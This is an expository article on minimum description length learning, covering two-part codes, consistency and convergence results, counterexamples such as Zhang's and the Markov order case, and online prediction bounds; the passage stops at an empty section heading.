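# When minimum description length fails to converge: consistency and overfitting in description-length learners

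## What is a description-length learner, and what would it mean for it to succeed?

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle, used in statistics and machine learning, that the best of several competing explanations of data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. Any regularity in a data set makes a shorter description possible, so a method that compresses well has found regularities, and proponents of MDL equate finding regularities with learning. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it.

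For each hypothesis in a fixed set, a description-length learner adds the bits needed to state the hypothesis to the bits needed to state the data with its help, then outputs the hypothesis with the smallest total. A vague hypothesis takes few bits to state but leaves most of the data to be described. A hypothesis that reproduces every accident of the sample leaves little to describe but takes many bits to state. This trade-off seems to protect against overfitting, which is fitting the noise in a sample and so predicting new cases badly, and Grünwald lists "No overfitting, automatically" among the attractions of minimum description length (MDL). He also mentions an exception that he and Langford constructed in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, a problem on which a standard MDL learner keeps choosing an inferior hypothesis however large the sample.

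Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best way to sort things into classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measurements, counting the description of the classes as part of the record. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, reached a similar criterion for time series, mostly independently, and coined the term MDL, which now covers a family of methods. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the two-part code, which states a hypothesis and then the data, as the oldest member of the family. One-part codes, which never single out a hypothesis, came later. The problem that Grünwald and Langford found concerns the two-part form.

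### Codes and priors

Counting the bits in a hypothesis requires a code, which assigns a binary string to each hypothesis. MDL works only with prefix-free codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's example of a prefix-free code assigns 0, 10 and 11 to the symbols a, b and c. The code 0, 10, 01 is not prefix-free, because 0 is the beginning of 01, and the string 010 could then mean either a followed by b or c followed by a. With a prefix-free code, a receiver can tell where each codeword ends without a separator, which is necessary when a description places the data directly after the hypothesis.

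By Kraft's inequality, a prefix-free code with lengths l₁, l₂, … exists if and only if the terms 2^(−l₁), 2^(−l₂), … add up to at most 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a short proof that maps each string of length l to an interval of width 2^(−l) between 0 and 1. The string 0 corresponds to the left half, 10 to the third quarter, and 11 to the last quarter. One string is a prefix of another exactly when its interval contains the other's. The intervals of prefix-free codewords therefore do not overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if the lengths satisfy the inequality, intervals of the corresponding widths can be placed side by side from the left end, widest first, and each interval then corresponds to a codeword.

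Let |h| be the length in bits of hypothesis h's codeword, and let π(h) = 2^(−|h|). By Kraft's inequality, these weights sum to at most 1, so they form what the literature calls a prior over hypotheses. Conversely, any non-negative weights that sum to at most 1 yield a code in which h's codeword has length −log₂ π(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior. Theorists usually drop the rounding because they use only the lengths, so a hypothesis with prior weight 0.1 has a length of about 3.3 bits.

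The prior's weights allocate a limited supply of short descriptions among the hypotheses, and they need not represent degrees of belief. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, state that they never sample from the prior or assume that anything came from it. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, at most 2^k hypotheses can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a designer can give any particular hypothesis a short description but cannot do this for all of them. One simple scheme in Grünwald's tutorial numbers the hypotheses and uses 2 log n + 1 bits to describe number n. These lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality strictly, and the millionth hypothesis takes about 41 bits.

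The designer must choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could always devise one that represents the observed data by the single digit 1, and such a short description would reveal nothing about the data.

### The two-part score

Suppose each case consists of an input and a label, 0 or 1, and a hypothesis is a rule that predicts the label from the input. Imagine a sender who has m labelled cases and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a rule h, which takes |h| bits. The receiver applies it and gets a full set of predicted labels, some of them wrong. The sender then has to say which ones. If the rule errs on k of the m cases, there are C(m, k) ways to choose k cases out of m, so pointing to the right set takes log C(m, k) bits. (The receiver also needs to know k. A fixed-length code for k takes log(m + 1) bits whatever the rule, so it changes no comparison.)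 Writing L_S(h) for the training error, the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong, the score is

λ|h| + log C(m, m·L_S(h))

and the learner outputs the rule with the lowest score. The factor λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 1 the score is a literal description length, and this is plain MDL; Grünwald and Langford found that most of the versions in use for classification come down to essentially this rule. Other values of λ give up the literal reading in exchange for control over how heavily a rule's length counts.

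Suppose a learner has 100 labelled cases and two candidate rules. The short rule has prior weight 0.1, so it takes 3.3 bits to encode, and it errs on 10 cases. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 cases out of 100, so identifying the errors takes another 44.0 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The short rule's total at λ = 1 is therefore 47.3 bits. The long rule takes 60 bits to encode and has no errors to list, so its total is 60 bits. Both totals are below the 100 bits needed to write out the labels directly, and the learner outputs the short rule, despite its 10 errors, because its total is the smallest.

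The learner's choice can change with more data. With the same error rates at 130 cases, the short rule has 13 errors to list, which takes about 58 bits and brings its total to 61, more than the long rule's 60. The gap widens with further cases. The choice also depends on λ. At the original 100 cases, the learner chooses the long rule for any λ below about 0.78.

For larger samples a smooth approximation is handier than counting subsets. The binary entropy

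H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the number of bits per toss that it takes, on average, to encode a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 0 for a coin that never lands heads, 1 for a fair coin, and 0.469 at p = 0.1. The cost of listing the errors is close to m·H(L_S(h)), and Zhu and Srebro bound the overshoot by log(m + 1) bits. In the example the approximation gives 46.9 bits against an exact 44.0. So the score is approximately

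λ|h| + m·H(L_S(h))

and the two versions have the same limiting behaviour.

Grünwald and Langford derive the entropy differently, which matters for what can go wrong. They assume that each label independently differs from the rule's prediction with probability θ, the noise rate. The probability of the observed labels is then θ^k (1 − θ)^(m−k), where k is the number of errors. Setting θ to the training error maximizes this probability, and minus the logarithm of the maximum is exactly m·H(L_S(h)). The second part of the score is therefore the right code length for errors that occur at random, at the same rate on every kind of input.

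Entropy is symmetric, so H(0.1) = H(0.9), and a rule that is wrong on 90 cases out of 100 would score as well as one that is wrong on 10. Zhu and Srebro therefore require the learner's output to have a training error of at most one half.

A companion quantity, the KL divergence, measures the waste from using the wrong code. For two coins with biases p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

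and it counts the extra bits per toss that one pays, on average, for encoding the p-coin with a code designed for the q-coin. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Encoding a 10% coin with a code for a 20% coin wastes 0.053 bits per toss, or 5.3 bits over 100 tosses. The same number governs luck. If a rule is wrong 20% of the time in general, the chance that it is wrong on 10 or fewer of 100 random cases is at most 2^(−5.3), about one in forty.

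### Risk, consistency and misspecification

Of the two error rates in that last calculation, only the risk is of lasting interest. The risk of a rule, L(h), is the probability that it mislabels a new case from the source that produced the sample. The theory assumes that cases are drawn independently from that source. Training error is a fair estimate of risk for a rule fixed in advance, but it tends to be too low for a rule that a learner picked from a very large set because it did well on the sample.

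The best hypothesis, h*, is the one with the lowest risk among those with positive prior weight, and L* is its risk. If infinitely many hypotheses approach a lowest risk that none of them attains, L* is the value they approach. L* is the best a learner can be expected to achieve with the hypotheses it has. As the sample grows, the risk of the learner's output may settle toward some value, called the limiting error, and the learner is consistent if that value is no greater than L*. If L* is 0.1, a learner with a limiting error of 0.1 is consistent even though it still makes mistakes. A limiting error of 0.15 might beat chance and be good enough for many applications, but the learner would be inconsistent, because even unlimited data would not have led it to a better rule among its own hypotheses.

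How serious the failure is depends partly on how accurate that better rule is and how short its description is. In the worst cases that Zhu and Srebro analyse, h* has a prior weight of at least 0.1, so its description is no longer than that of the short rule in the example above. The inconsistent learner in these cases therefore does worse than a rule that is simple to describe.

*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) defines two kinds of guarantee about a learner's error as the sample grows. Both cover a set of problems, where a problem is a data source together with a prior. A per-problem guarantee fixes the problem, lets the sample grow, and then takes the largest limiting error over all problems. A uniform guarantee takes the worst problem at each sample size and then lets the sample grow. Suppose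 a learner has an excess risk of 0.1 on each problem until the sample reaches some size N, and none after that, where N varies by problem and can be arbitrarily large. The learner is consistent on every problem, but at any given sample size there is a problem on which its excess risk is still 0.1, so it has no uniform guarantee of consistency. Someone with a fixed amount of data and an unknown source needs the uniform guarantee, because only that one comes with a sample size known beforehand.

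A problem is well-specified if one of the learner's hypotheses expresses the true distribution, and misspecified, or agnostic, if none does. Being well-specified is a strict condition in classification because each rule has a single noise rate. The labels must be the predictions of h* with errors added at a constant rate, independently of the input. Suppose a spam filter is wrong on 10% of messages. If every message has the same 10% chance of error, the problem is well-specified. If the filter is always right on four fifths of the mail and wrong half the time on the rest, its risk is still 10%, and it may still be the best filter available to the learner, but the problem is misspecified. The errors now depend on the message, and a code that assumes a constant error rate does not account for that pattern.

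Models in applied work are usually misspecified. Grünwald's examples of wrong but useful models include naive Bayes for spam filtering and hidden Markov models for speech recognition. Rissanen rejected methods that assume the model contains the true distribution, because he thought this was usually false. Grünwald considers it an advantage of MDL that its procedures make sense without that assumption, and he uses consistency only as a sanity check for the idealised case where one of the model's distributions generates the data. A learner designed on these grounds should come close to the best available hypothesis even when all the hypotheses are wrong, which is the standard Zhu and Srebro apply in their agnostic analyses.

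### The penalty per example

Dividing the score by m does not change which rule has the lowest one, and it shows what happens to the penalty as data accumulate:

(λ/m)·|h| + H(L_S(h))

As the number of examples m grows, the entropy term for any single rule converges to the entropy of its risk. The description-length term goes to zero for any fixed λ, because each bit of description adds λ/m per example. At λ = 1, the 60-bit rule's description adds 0.6 bits per example at 100 examples and 0.006 at 10,000.

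A learner can find a complex best rule only if the complexity penalty per example eventually becomes negligible. Suppose instead that λ grew in proportion to the sample, say λ = m/10, so that every bit of description added a tenth of a bit per example at any sample size. The 60-bit rule's penalty would then be 6 bits per example, although writing out the labels raw takes only one. The short rule, with its 10% errors, would score about 0.8, and the learner would still choose it after a million examples, even if the long rule never made a mistake.

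But as the per-example penalty falls, the learner can also select rules whose only merit is that they fit the sample. At λ = 1, a rule with no training errors beats a short rule with 10% errors whenever its description is shorter than roughly 0.47 bits per case. That limit is 47 bits at 100 cases and about 4,700 bits at 10,000, and the number of rules a code can fit within it doubles with every extra bit. If λ instead grows like the square root of m, the per-example penalty still vanishes, but the limit at 10,000 cases is only 47 bits. Both schedules eventually allow a best rule of any finite length, but they differ in how many bad rules they admit along the way. The question for plain MDL is therefore whether the learner can still succeed when the penalty falls as fast as 1/m.

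## When is it guaranteed to reach the truth?

Plain MDL does succeed, although its penalty per example fades as fast as 1/m, on problems where the true distribution is one of the learner's own hypotheses. The theorem behind this concerns hypotheses that are probability distributions. Suppose m observations come independently from a distribution p*, and the learner has a list of candidate distributions, possibly infinite, on which each candidate q has a description of |q| bits. As before, the weights 2^(−|q|) add up to at most 1. Stating the observations with the help of q takes −log q(x₁, …, x_m) bits, so the learner outputs the candidate with the lowest value of

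λ|q| − log q(x₁, …, x_m)

A classification rule fits this scheme once it has a noise rate attached.

Barron and Cover (1991) proved in *Minimum complexity density estimation* that if p* is on the list, then with probability 1 there is a sample size beyond which the learner at λ = 1 always outputs p*. This is stronger than consistency, which doesn't require the learner to output exactly p*.

A short proof rests on Kraft's inequality. For a single wrong candidate the conclusion is easy. When the data come from p*, the likelihood ratio q(x₁, …, x_m)/p*(x₁, …, x_m) shrinks by about KL(p*‖q) bits per observation, so q eventually falls behind by more than any fixed difference in description length. But an infinite list has infinitely many wrong candidates, and at every sample size some of them may happen to fit the data far better than p* does. The proof therefore treats them all together, through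 the weighted sum

W_m = Σ over q ≠ p* of 2^(−|q|) · q(x₁, …, x_m)/p*(x₁, …, x_m)

Because the weights have a finite total, W_m is also, up to a constant, the likelihood ratio of a pooled distribution to p*. The pooled distribution draws a wrong candidate according to the weights, then draws all the data from that candidate. Long sequences from any wrong candidate have different frequencies from those of p*, so the pooled distribution and p* share no typical infinite sequences. Doob's theory of martingales implies that the ratio therefore tends to 0 when the data come from p*. Once W_m is below 2^(−|p*|), so is each of its terms, and every wrong candidate then has a longer total description than p*.

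The argument also covers λ above 1, where the weights 2^(−λ|q|) are even smaller. For λ below 1 the sum of the weights can be infinite, and the argument fails. The argument doesn't give a sample size at any λ, because W_m eventually falls below the threshold but how soon depends on what else is on the list.

### The index of resolvability

A learner with a limited sample often does better to output something simpler than the truth. Suppose p* takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the list also contains an approximation q that takes 20 bits to describe but needs 0.05 more bits per observation on average to encode the data, so KL(p*‖q) = 0.05. With 1,000 observations, choosing p* adds 1 bit per observation for its description, while choosing q adds 0.07 (0.02 for its description and 0.05 for its inaccuracy). The truth gives the shorter total description only after 19,600 observations.

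Barron and Cover's index of resolvability is the lowest such cost over the whole list:

R_m(p*) = min over q of { KL(p*‖q) + |q|/m }

(The introduction to their paper has a misprint that puts the divergence in the denominator. *Correction to "Minimum Complexity Density Estimation"* (Barron and Cover, 1991) fixed this a few months later.) The index remains meaningful when p* is not on the list. For m tosses of a coin of unknown bias, a designer can list biases about 1/√m apart, which takes roughly ½ log m bits per entry. With 10,000 tosses, using the nearest listed bias adds less than 0.0001 bits per toss and describing it adds about 0.0007, so the index is below 0.001 bits.

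The index R_m(p*) bounds the expected excess, per observation, of the learner's total description over the ideal one. Someone who knew p* could encode the data in −log p*(x₁, …, x_m) bits. For any fixed q, the two-part description is longer than this by m·KL(p*‖q) + |q| bits in expectation, and the learner's total is never more than the total for q. Dividing by m and minimizing over q gives the bound.

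A short total does not guarantee an accurate estimate, however, because a candidate may happen to fit this sample. Barron and Cover showed that for λ above 1 the index also bounds the distance between the learner's output and p*, up to a constant factor. At λ = 1, when the list contains candidates arbitrarily close to p* but not necessarily p* itself, they proved only a weaker kind of convergence, with no rate.

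### A finite-sample bound at λ = 2

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008) give a short proof for λ = 2 in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, which they credit to Li's doctoral thesis. The proof uses natural logarithms, so |q| is now in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and the code's weights e^(−|q|) must add up to at most 1.

The proof measures closeness by the affinity

A(p*, q) = ∫ √(p*·q)

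which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outcomes in common. The loss is −2 ln A, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. KL divergence would be the more obvious loss, but it is infinite whenever q gives zero probability to something that p* sometimes produces. As Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, points out, a learner can have a positive chance of choosing such a q at every sample size. If the logarithms of all the likelihood ratios stay between −B and B for a single observation, the bound below also holds for KL divergence, with an extra factor of at most 2 + B.

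Write x for the whole sample. For any fixed q, the expected value of √(q(x)/p*(x)) is A(p*, q)^m. Taking the expectation means multiplying by p* and integrating, which turns the expression into the integral of √(p*·q), and independence makes the m observations contribute one factor each. The quotient

r_q = √(q(x)/p*(x)) / A(p*, q)^m

therefore has expected value 1. Now add these quotients up over the list, each with its weight:

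S = Σ over q of e^(−|q|) · r_q

The expected value of S is at most 1, by Kraft's inequality.

Let q̂ be the learner's output. It depends on the sample, so r_q̂ need not have expected value 1. But S contains a term for every candidate and no term is negative, so the term for q̂ is at most S. Taking logarithms, doubling and rearranging gives

−2m ln A(p*, q̂) ≤ ln(p*(x)/q̂(x)) + 2|q̂| + 2 ln S

The first two terms on the right are the learner's score at λ = 2, apart from ln p*(x), which is the same for every candidate. Since q̂ minimises the score, replacing it there by any fixed q can only increase the right-hand side. The expected value of ln(p*(x)/q(x)) is m·KL(p*‖q). By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of ln S is at most the logarithm of the expected value of S, so it is at most 0. Dividing by m leaves

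E[−2 ln A(p*, q̂)] ≤ min over q of { KL(p*‖q) + 2|q|/m }

The right-hand side is the index of resolvability with a doubled penalty. It does not depend on how many wrong candidates the list contains or what they look like, so the guarantee is uniform. If p* is on the list with a description of 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, the expected loss after 1,000 observations is at most 0.0139. The largest gap between the probabilities that p* and q̂ give to the same event is at most √(−2 ln A), so on average it is at most 0.12 after 1,000 observations and 0.012 after 100,000.

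By Markov's inequality, the probability that 2 ln S exceeds τ is at most e^(−τ/2), so the loss on a given sample rarely exceeds that sample's excess description length per observation by more than a few multiples of 1/m.

The value 2 comes from the square root. For another λ the same steps work with the power 1/λ, because multiplying the logarithm by λ then leaves one copy of ln(q(x)/p*(x)) and λ copies of |q|. The result is

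E[−λ ln ∫ p*^(1−1/λ) · q̂^(1/λ)] ≤ min over q of { KL(p*‖q) + λ|q|/m }

At λ = 1 the integral becomes the integral of q̂ alone. That is 1 for any q̂ that confines itself to outcomes possible under p*, so the left-hand side is 0 however bad the estimate, and the inequality is true but useless. Zhang's theorem for every λ above 1 makes the deterioration explicit. In terms of the affinity, for λ between 1 and 2,

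E[−2 ln A(p*, q̂)] ≤ (1/(λ − 1)) · min over q of { KL(p*‖q) + λ|q|/m }

The factor in front is 1 at λ = 2, 10 at λ = 1.1 and 100 at λ = 1.01.

Barron and colleagues extend the λ = 2 bound from a list of distributions to uncountable families, provided that the penalty on each distribution is large enough to cover both the description length of some listed substitute and the error from using it. For smooth one-parameter families, such as coins of unknown bias, bounds of this kind shrink like (ln m)/m, while the best possible rate is 1/m. Zhang removes the logarithm with a refined bound in which candidates far from p* contribute little.

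### Plain MDL has no uniform rate

Zhang gave an example at λ = 1 in which a false candidate beats the true distribution at any chosen sample size, so the proof's failure there is not a defect of the proof method.

Suppose the sample size is m and the true distribution p* is uniform on 2N outcomes, with N far larger than m. The list contains p*, with weight 1/4, and 2^m false candidates that share the remaining 3/4 equally. Each false candidate is uniform on a randomly chosen half of the outcomes and zero on the rest.

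With m = 20, there are about a million false candidates. The true distribution takes 2 bits to name and log(2N) bits for each observation, for a total of 22 + 20 log N. A false candidate takes 20.4 bits to name. If all 20 observations lie in its half of the outcomes, each needs only log N bits, and the total is 20.4 + 20 log N, which is 1.6 bits less than for the true distribution. The chance that a given random half contains all 20 observations is about one in a million, but with a million candidates, the probability that at least one fits the whole sample is about 63% when N is large. Zhang's formal argument gives at least 39% at every sample size. When this happens, the learner outputs a distribution under which half of the possible outcomes can never occur.

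A slightly heavier penalty prevents this. In examples of this form, the truth always has the lowest total once the sample has at least 18 observations at λ = 1.1, or at least four at λ = 2.

None of this contradicts Barron and Cover's theorem. If we keep the list built for 20 observations and collect ten more, each false candidate fits all the data with a probability of about one in a billion, and the chance that any of the million still does is about one in a thousand. The learner therefore recovers quickly on this list. But a list built for 30 observations causes the same trouble at 30, and such a list can be built for any larger number of observations. Plain MDL is consistent on every fixed list that contains p*, but no single rate of convergence holds for all of them.

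The guarantee for single problems also depends on p* itself being on the list. Zhang adds, without writing out the construction, that when p* is missing, plain MDL can fail to converge on one fixed problem even though the index of resolvability tends to 0. An index that tends to 0 means that the list contains ever better approximations to p* whose description lengths are small relative to the sample size.

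Some priors do restore a rate at λ = 1. Zhang's results, which first appeared in *On the convergence of MDL density estimation* (2004), include bounds of this sort:

E[−2 ln A(p*, q̂)] ≤ 4 · min over q of { KL(p*‖q) + |q|/m } + (3/m) · ln Σ over q of e^(−2|q|/3)

This bound is one of a family in which the exponent 2/3 can be replaced by any number between 0 and 1, which changes the constants. The last term shrinks like 1/m if the sum is finite and the prior does not change with the sample size. The code that uses 2 log n + 1 bits for hypothesis number n meets both conditions. Its sum is about 2.3, so the last term is about 2.5/m. In Zhang's example, the prior changes with the sample size and the sum grows like 2^(m/3). The last term therefore settles near ln 2, which is exactly the loss −2 ln A of a false candidate.

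Zhang calls the condition on the prior rather mild and concludes that plain MDL usually converges "when used with care". But the sum is infinite for every exponent below 1 under a heavy-tailed prior, where hypothesis number k has a code length of only about log k bits. Grünwald and Langford use such priors in their misspecified counterexample.

Without any condition on the prior, a guarantee weaker than closeness still holds at a uniform rate. Zhang proved that, for any event fixed before seeing the data, the expected gap between its probability under q̂ and its frequency in the sample is at most 2a + √(2a), where a is the index of resolvability (in nats) plus (ln 2)/m. If p* has a 10-bit description, the bound is about 0.14 at 1,000 observations and 0.013 at 100,000. The false candidates in the example also satisfy the bound. A random half of the outcomes contains about half of the even-numbered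 ones, so a false candidate gives "even" nearly the right probability. Nobody could have singled out the events it gets badly wrong, such as the half it excludes, before seeing which candidate the learner chose.

### Purely random label noise

On any single well-specified classification problem, with its constant noise rate L*, plain MDL is consistent, as Grünwald and Langford noted on the strength of Barron and Cover's analysis. For a uniform guarantee, Zhu and Srebro derive a limiting error of at most

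2L*(1 − L*)

from Zhang's result about events fixed in advance.

The event that a label differs from the prediction of h* depends on the problem, not on the sample, and its true probability is L*. The learner outputs a rule ĥ with a fitted noise rate θ of at most one half. If ĥ and h* disagree on a fraction d of inputs, the learner's distribution gives the event probability d(1 − θ) + (1 − d)θ. By Zhang's result, this probability must approach L* as the sample grows, so d approaches (L* − θ)/(1 − 2θ), which is largest at θ = 0, where it equals L*. The actual risk of ĥ is d(1 − L*) + (1 − d)L*, which equals 2L*(1 − L*) when d = L*.

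With 10% noise the bound is 0.18. The extreme case is a rule that reproduces every label in the sample, including the flipped ones. On new inputs it disagrees with h* about as often as the noisy labels do, but independently of which new labels the noise flips, so its error rate is nearly the sum of the two disagreement rates.

Zhu and Srebro also show that the uniform limiting error at λ = 1 is strictly greater than L*. It is an open question whether this error can be as large as 2L*(1 − L*).

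The other penalty weights in this setting are also listed as open. For λ above 1, the affinity bound appears to settle the question. The bound applies to rules paired with noise rates, and listing the m + 1 possible training error rates adds only about log m bits. The expected loss then tends to 0 at a speed that depends only on λ and the prior weight of h*. When L* is below one half, a rule that disagrees with h* on a fixed fraction of inputs cannot have a loss near 0. If this is right, the uniform limiting error is L* for every λ above 1 and jumps to a larger value at λ = 1, although convergence becomes very slow as λ approaches 1.

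### Right predictions from the wrong model

With dependent data, a learner can predict as well as p* without ever identifying it. Suppose p* and another hypothesis give different probabilities to the first observation but agree on everything after it. Further data can't distinguish them, so the learner may output the wrong one forever, but its predictions will still match those of p* from the second observation on.

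Guarantees about prediction can hold even when the true hypothesis cannot be identified. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that predictions from a weighted average of hypotheses become indistinguishable from those of the true distribution if the truth has positive weight. Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* proves a similar result for the single distribution that plain MDL selects. For any countable class that contains the truth, the selected distribution's predictions merge with the true ones, even if the observations are dependent or the hypotheses cannot be told apart. The theory of sequential prediction covers how many errors a learner may make along the way.

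A description-length method can choose the wrong model even when the data are fair coin tosses. The order of a Markov chain is the number of preceding symbols on which the next symbol depends, so independent coin tosses have order 0. Csiszár and Shields (2000), in *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator*, studied methods that estimate the order from a single long sequence with no upper limit on the answer. They proved that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) settles on the correct order with probability 1. But the Bayesian or MDL estimators that BIC is supposed to approximate fail when the symbols are independent and uniformly distributed, as fair coin tosses are.

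These estimators compute a one-part code length for each order and pick the order with the shortest one. One version uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each symbol from counts of the symbols that followed the same context earlier, with one half added to each count. The other uses normalized maximum likelihood, which takes the probability of the data under the best-fitting chain of each order and rescales it so that the probabilities of all possible sequences sum to 1.

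The Krichevsky–Trofimov code can describe fair coin tosses in fewer bits at a high order than at the true order, 0. Take 1,000 tosses with 500 heads. At order 0, the code has to learn the coin's bias from the data and needs about 1,005.3 bits. At order 30 there are about a billion possible contexts, so almost certainly none occurs twice. With no counts to use, the code gives every toss a probability of one half and needs exactly 1,000 bits. For m tosses, the excess from learning the bias grows like ½ log m, while a high enough order has no such excess. Adding the bits needed to name the order only delays the failure, because the orders needed grow like log m and take only about 2 log log m bits to name. Normalized maximum likelihood has the same weakness. When no context repeats, a chain of order 30 fits the data perfectly, and the rescaling adds at most 1,000 bits because there are only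 2^1000 possible sequences, each with a fitted probability of at most 1.

BIC avoids this failure because it penalizes every parameter, including those for contexts that never occur in the data. Its penalty for a binary chain of order k is 2^k · ½ log m, which for m of about 1,000 is 5 bits at order 0 and more than 5 billion at order 30. At high orders this penalty is far too large as an approximation to the description length, but its size stops BIC from choosing too high an order. The two description-length estimators are also consistent if the user sets an upper limit on the order in advance.

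Barron and Cover's theorem does not apply to these estimators, because each order covers a continuous range of chains, and a continuous prior gives an exactly fair coin zero probability. Giving the fair coin its own codeword and naming the orders with a prefix-free code would restore the guarantee, because the coin's codeword has a fixed length and the codewords for higher orders eventually grow longer than that.

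The mistake hardly affects prediction. In a context that has not occurred before, the order-30 code gives the next toss a probability of exactly one half, which is correct. The order-0 code is slightly off, since after 516 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives heads a probability of 0.516. The estimated order is misleading if someone takes it at face value. A user who fitted a chain of order 30 by maximum likelihood would assign probability 0 or 1 to the next toss in each of the thousand or so contexts seen so far and would have no estimate for the others. A user who took the order as a fact about the source would conclude that each toss depends on the previous 30.

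## Does the guarantee carry over to predicting a sequence step by step?

A weather forecaster predicts the chance of rain one day at a time, seeing each day's outcome before predicting the next. Barron and Cover's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires independent observations and each day may depend on all the days before it. A guarantee still holds if the true source is on the learner's list, but it allows very large errors along the way.

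In this setting each hypothesis is a model ν of the whole sequence. It gives a probability ν(past) to the symbols seen so far, whatever they are, and therefore also a probability for each possible next symbol. The list of models is finite or countably infinite, and each model has a prior weight and a description length |ν| as before. At every step the learner finds the model with the lowest value of

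λ|ν| + log 1/ν(past)

and uses that model's probabilities for the next symbol. It then sees the symbol and chooses again, possibly a different model.

The squared error of one prediction is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability, summed over the possible symbols. Theorists add up the expected squared error over infinitely many steps. If the total is finite, the error must tend to zero. KL divergence would not work here because, as with independent data, it is infinite whenever the learner chooses a model that rules out a symbol that can occur.

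Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that at λ = 1 MDL's total expected squared error is at most 21/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model. The bound for a Bayesian mixture, which predicts with the weighted average of all the models, is ln(1/w). If the true model has a 20-bit description, 1/w is about a million, so the bounds are about 22 million for MDL and 13.9 for the mixture. Each additional bit doubles the MDL bound and adds about 0.7 to the Bayesian one.

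For binary symbols, a squared error of 0.01 means the predicted probability is off by 0.07. The expected number of steps with a larger error is at most about 1,400 for the mixture and 2.2 billion for MDL. Neither bound limits how late in the sequence those steps can come.

### Elimination and averaging

The gap is easiest to see when every model predicts with certainty. Suppose there are about a million models. Model number i predicts i − 1 ones followed by zeros forever, and the true model, last on the list, predicts ones forever. All the weights are close to 2^(−20), but each is slightly smaller than the one before it. At step 1 the learner chooses model 1, which predicts a zero. A one arrives and eliminates model 1, so the learner moves on to model 2, which predicts a zero at step 2. The learner makes about a million wrong predictions in a row, and its total squared error is about 2.1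 million. The mixture's total squared error is only about 1.3, because at each step only one of the surviving models predicts a zero.

Hutter compares two learners for models of this kind in general. One predicts with the weighted majority and makes at most log(1/w) errors, where w is the true model's prior weight, because each error eliminates at least half of the surviving weight. For a 20-bit model, that is at most 20 errors. The other follows the single best model and may eliminate only one model per error. A light-tailed prior restores a rate for independent data but does not prevent this. If model number n takes 2 log n bits to describe, the learner can still make n − 1 errors before reaching it.

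For random sequences the extra term comes from switching between models. Let ρ(x) be the largest value of 2^(−|ν|)·ν(x) over all models, where x is the past. Poland and Hutter begin with a variant of the learner that evaluates ρ for the past extended by each possible next symbol and predicts in proportion to the results. Its total expected KL divergence from the truth is at most ln(1/w), as for the mixture, plus the expected sum over all steps of

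ln( Σ over a of ρ(xa) / ρ(x) )

This logarithm is 0 for a mixture, because the probabilities of all the continuations of x add up to the probability of x. It can be positive for ρ, because different models may be best for different continuations.

The true model is on the list, so the true probability of any past x is at most ρ(x)/w. Since ln u is at most u − 1, the expected logarithm at each step is at most 1/w times the increase in the sum of ρ over all strings when the strings become one symbol longer. These increases telescope, and the sum of ρ over all strings of a given length never exceeds 1, so the extra term is at most 1/w. Moving from this variant to the ordinary learner, which commits to one model before predicting, raises the constant to 21.

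Poland and Hutter show that the total error can be of order 1/w even when all the models are coins. Their list contains a fair coin, which is the true one, and N coins whose probabilities of heads are 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, all with equal weights. The total error is at least (N − 4)/84, or about 11,900 for a million coins. But the error falls like 1/m after m tosses, so the total takes an astronomically long time to build up. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice, unlike a million wrong predictions in a row, and doubt that cumulative error is the right measure of convergence speed.

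### Models that never settle

With dependent or changing sources, the learner may switch models forever. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, both models give the next symbol a probability of being one that approaches 1. The true model gives a zero the probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 and so on, and the other gives it 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32, 1/32 and so on. The sequence is all ones with probability about 47%. In that case, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the past approaches 0.742, alternating above and below it. If the ratio of the prior weights is exactly the inverse of that limit, the learner switches models at every step. This does no harm, because the two models' predictions converge.

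Hutter's proof that plain MDL's predictions merge with the true ones allows for such switching. The ratio of the probability a model assigns to the past to the true probability converges with probability 1. If the limit is 0, the model's total description length eventually exceeds that of the truth, and the learner drops the model. If the limit is positive, an extension of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that the model's predictions merge with the true ones. This completes the proof for a finite list of models. For an infinite list, Hutter pools all models beyond some point into a single weighted average and shows that the probability of the learner returning to them infinitely often can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a point far enough down the list.

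The merging covers the entire future of the sequence, and no bound in terms of w exists for the error in predicting that whole future. Suppose the list contains "ones forever" and "n ones, then zeros forever", and the second is true. A learner that starts with the simpler model is wrong about the distant future until step n, and n can be any number. Bayesian prediction has no such bound either.

The results extend to classification. Poland and Hutter let each model assign probabilities to labels given an input, and their bounds then hold for any sequence of inputs. The labels must still follow one of the listed models. Hutter calls it an "exaggerated claim" that MDL, unlike Bayesian inference, can be used when the truth is not on the list. MDL can still be used in that case, but the guarantee requires the truth to be at least close to some listed model.

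### One-part codes on random data

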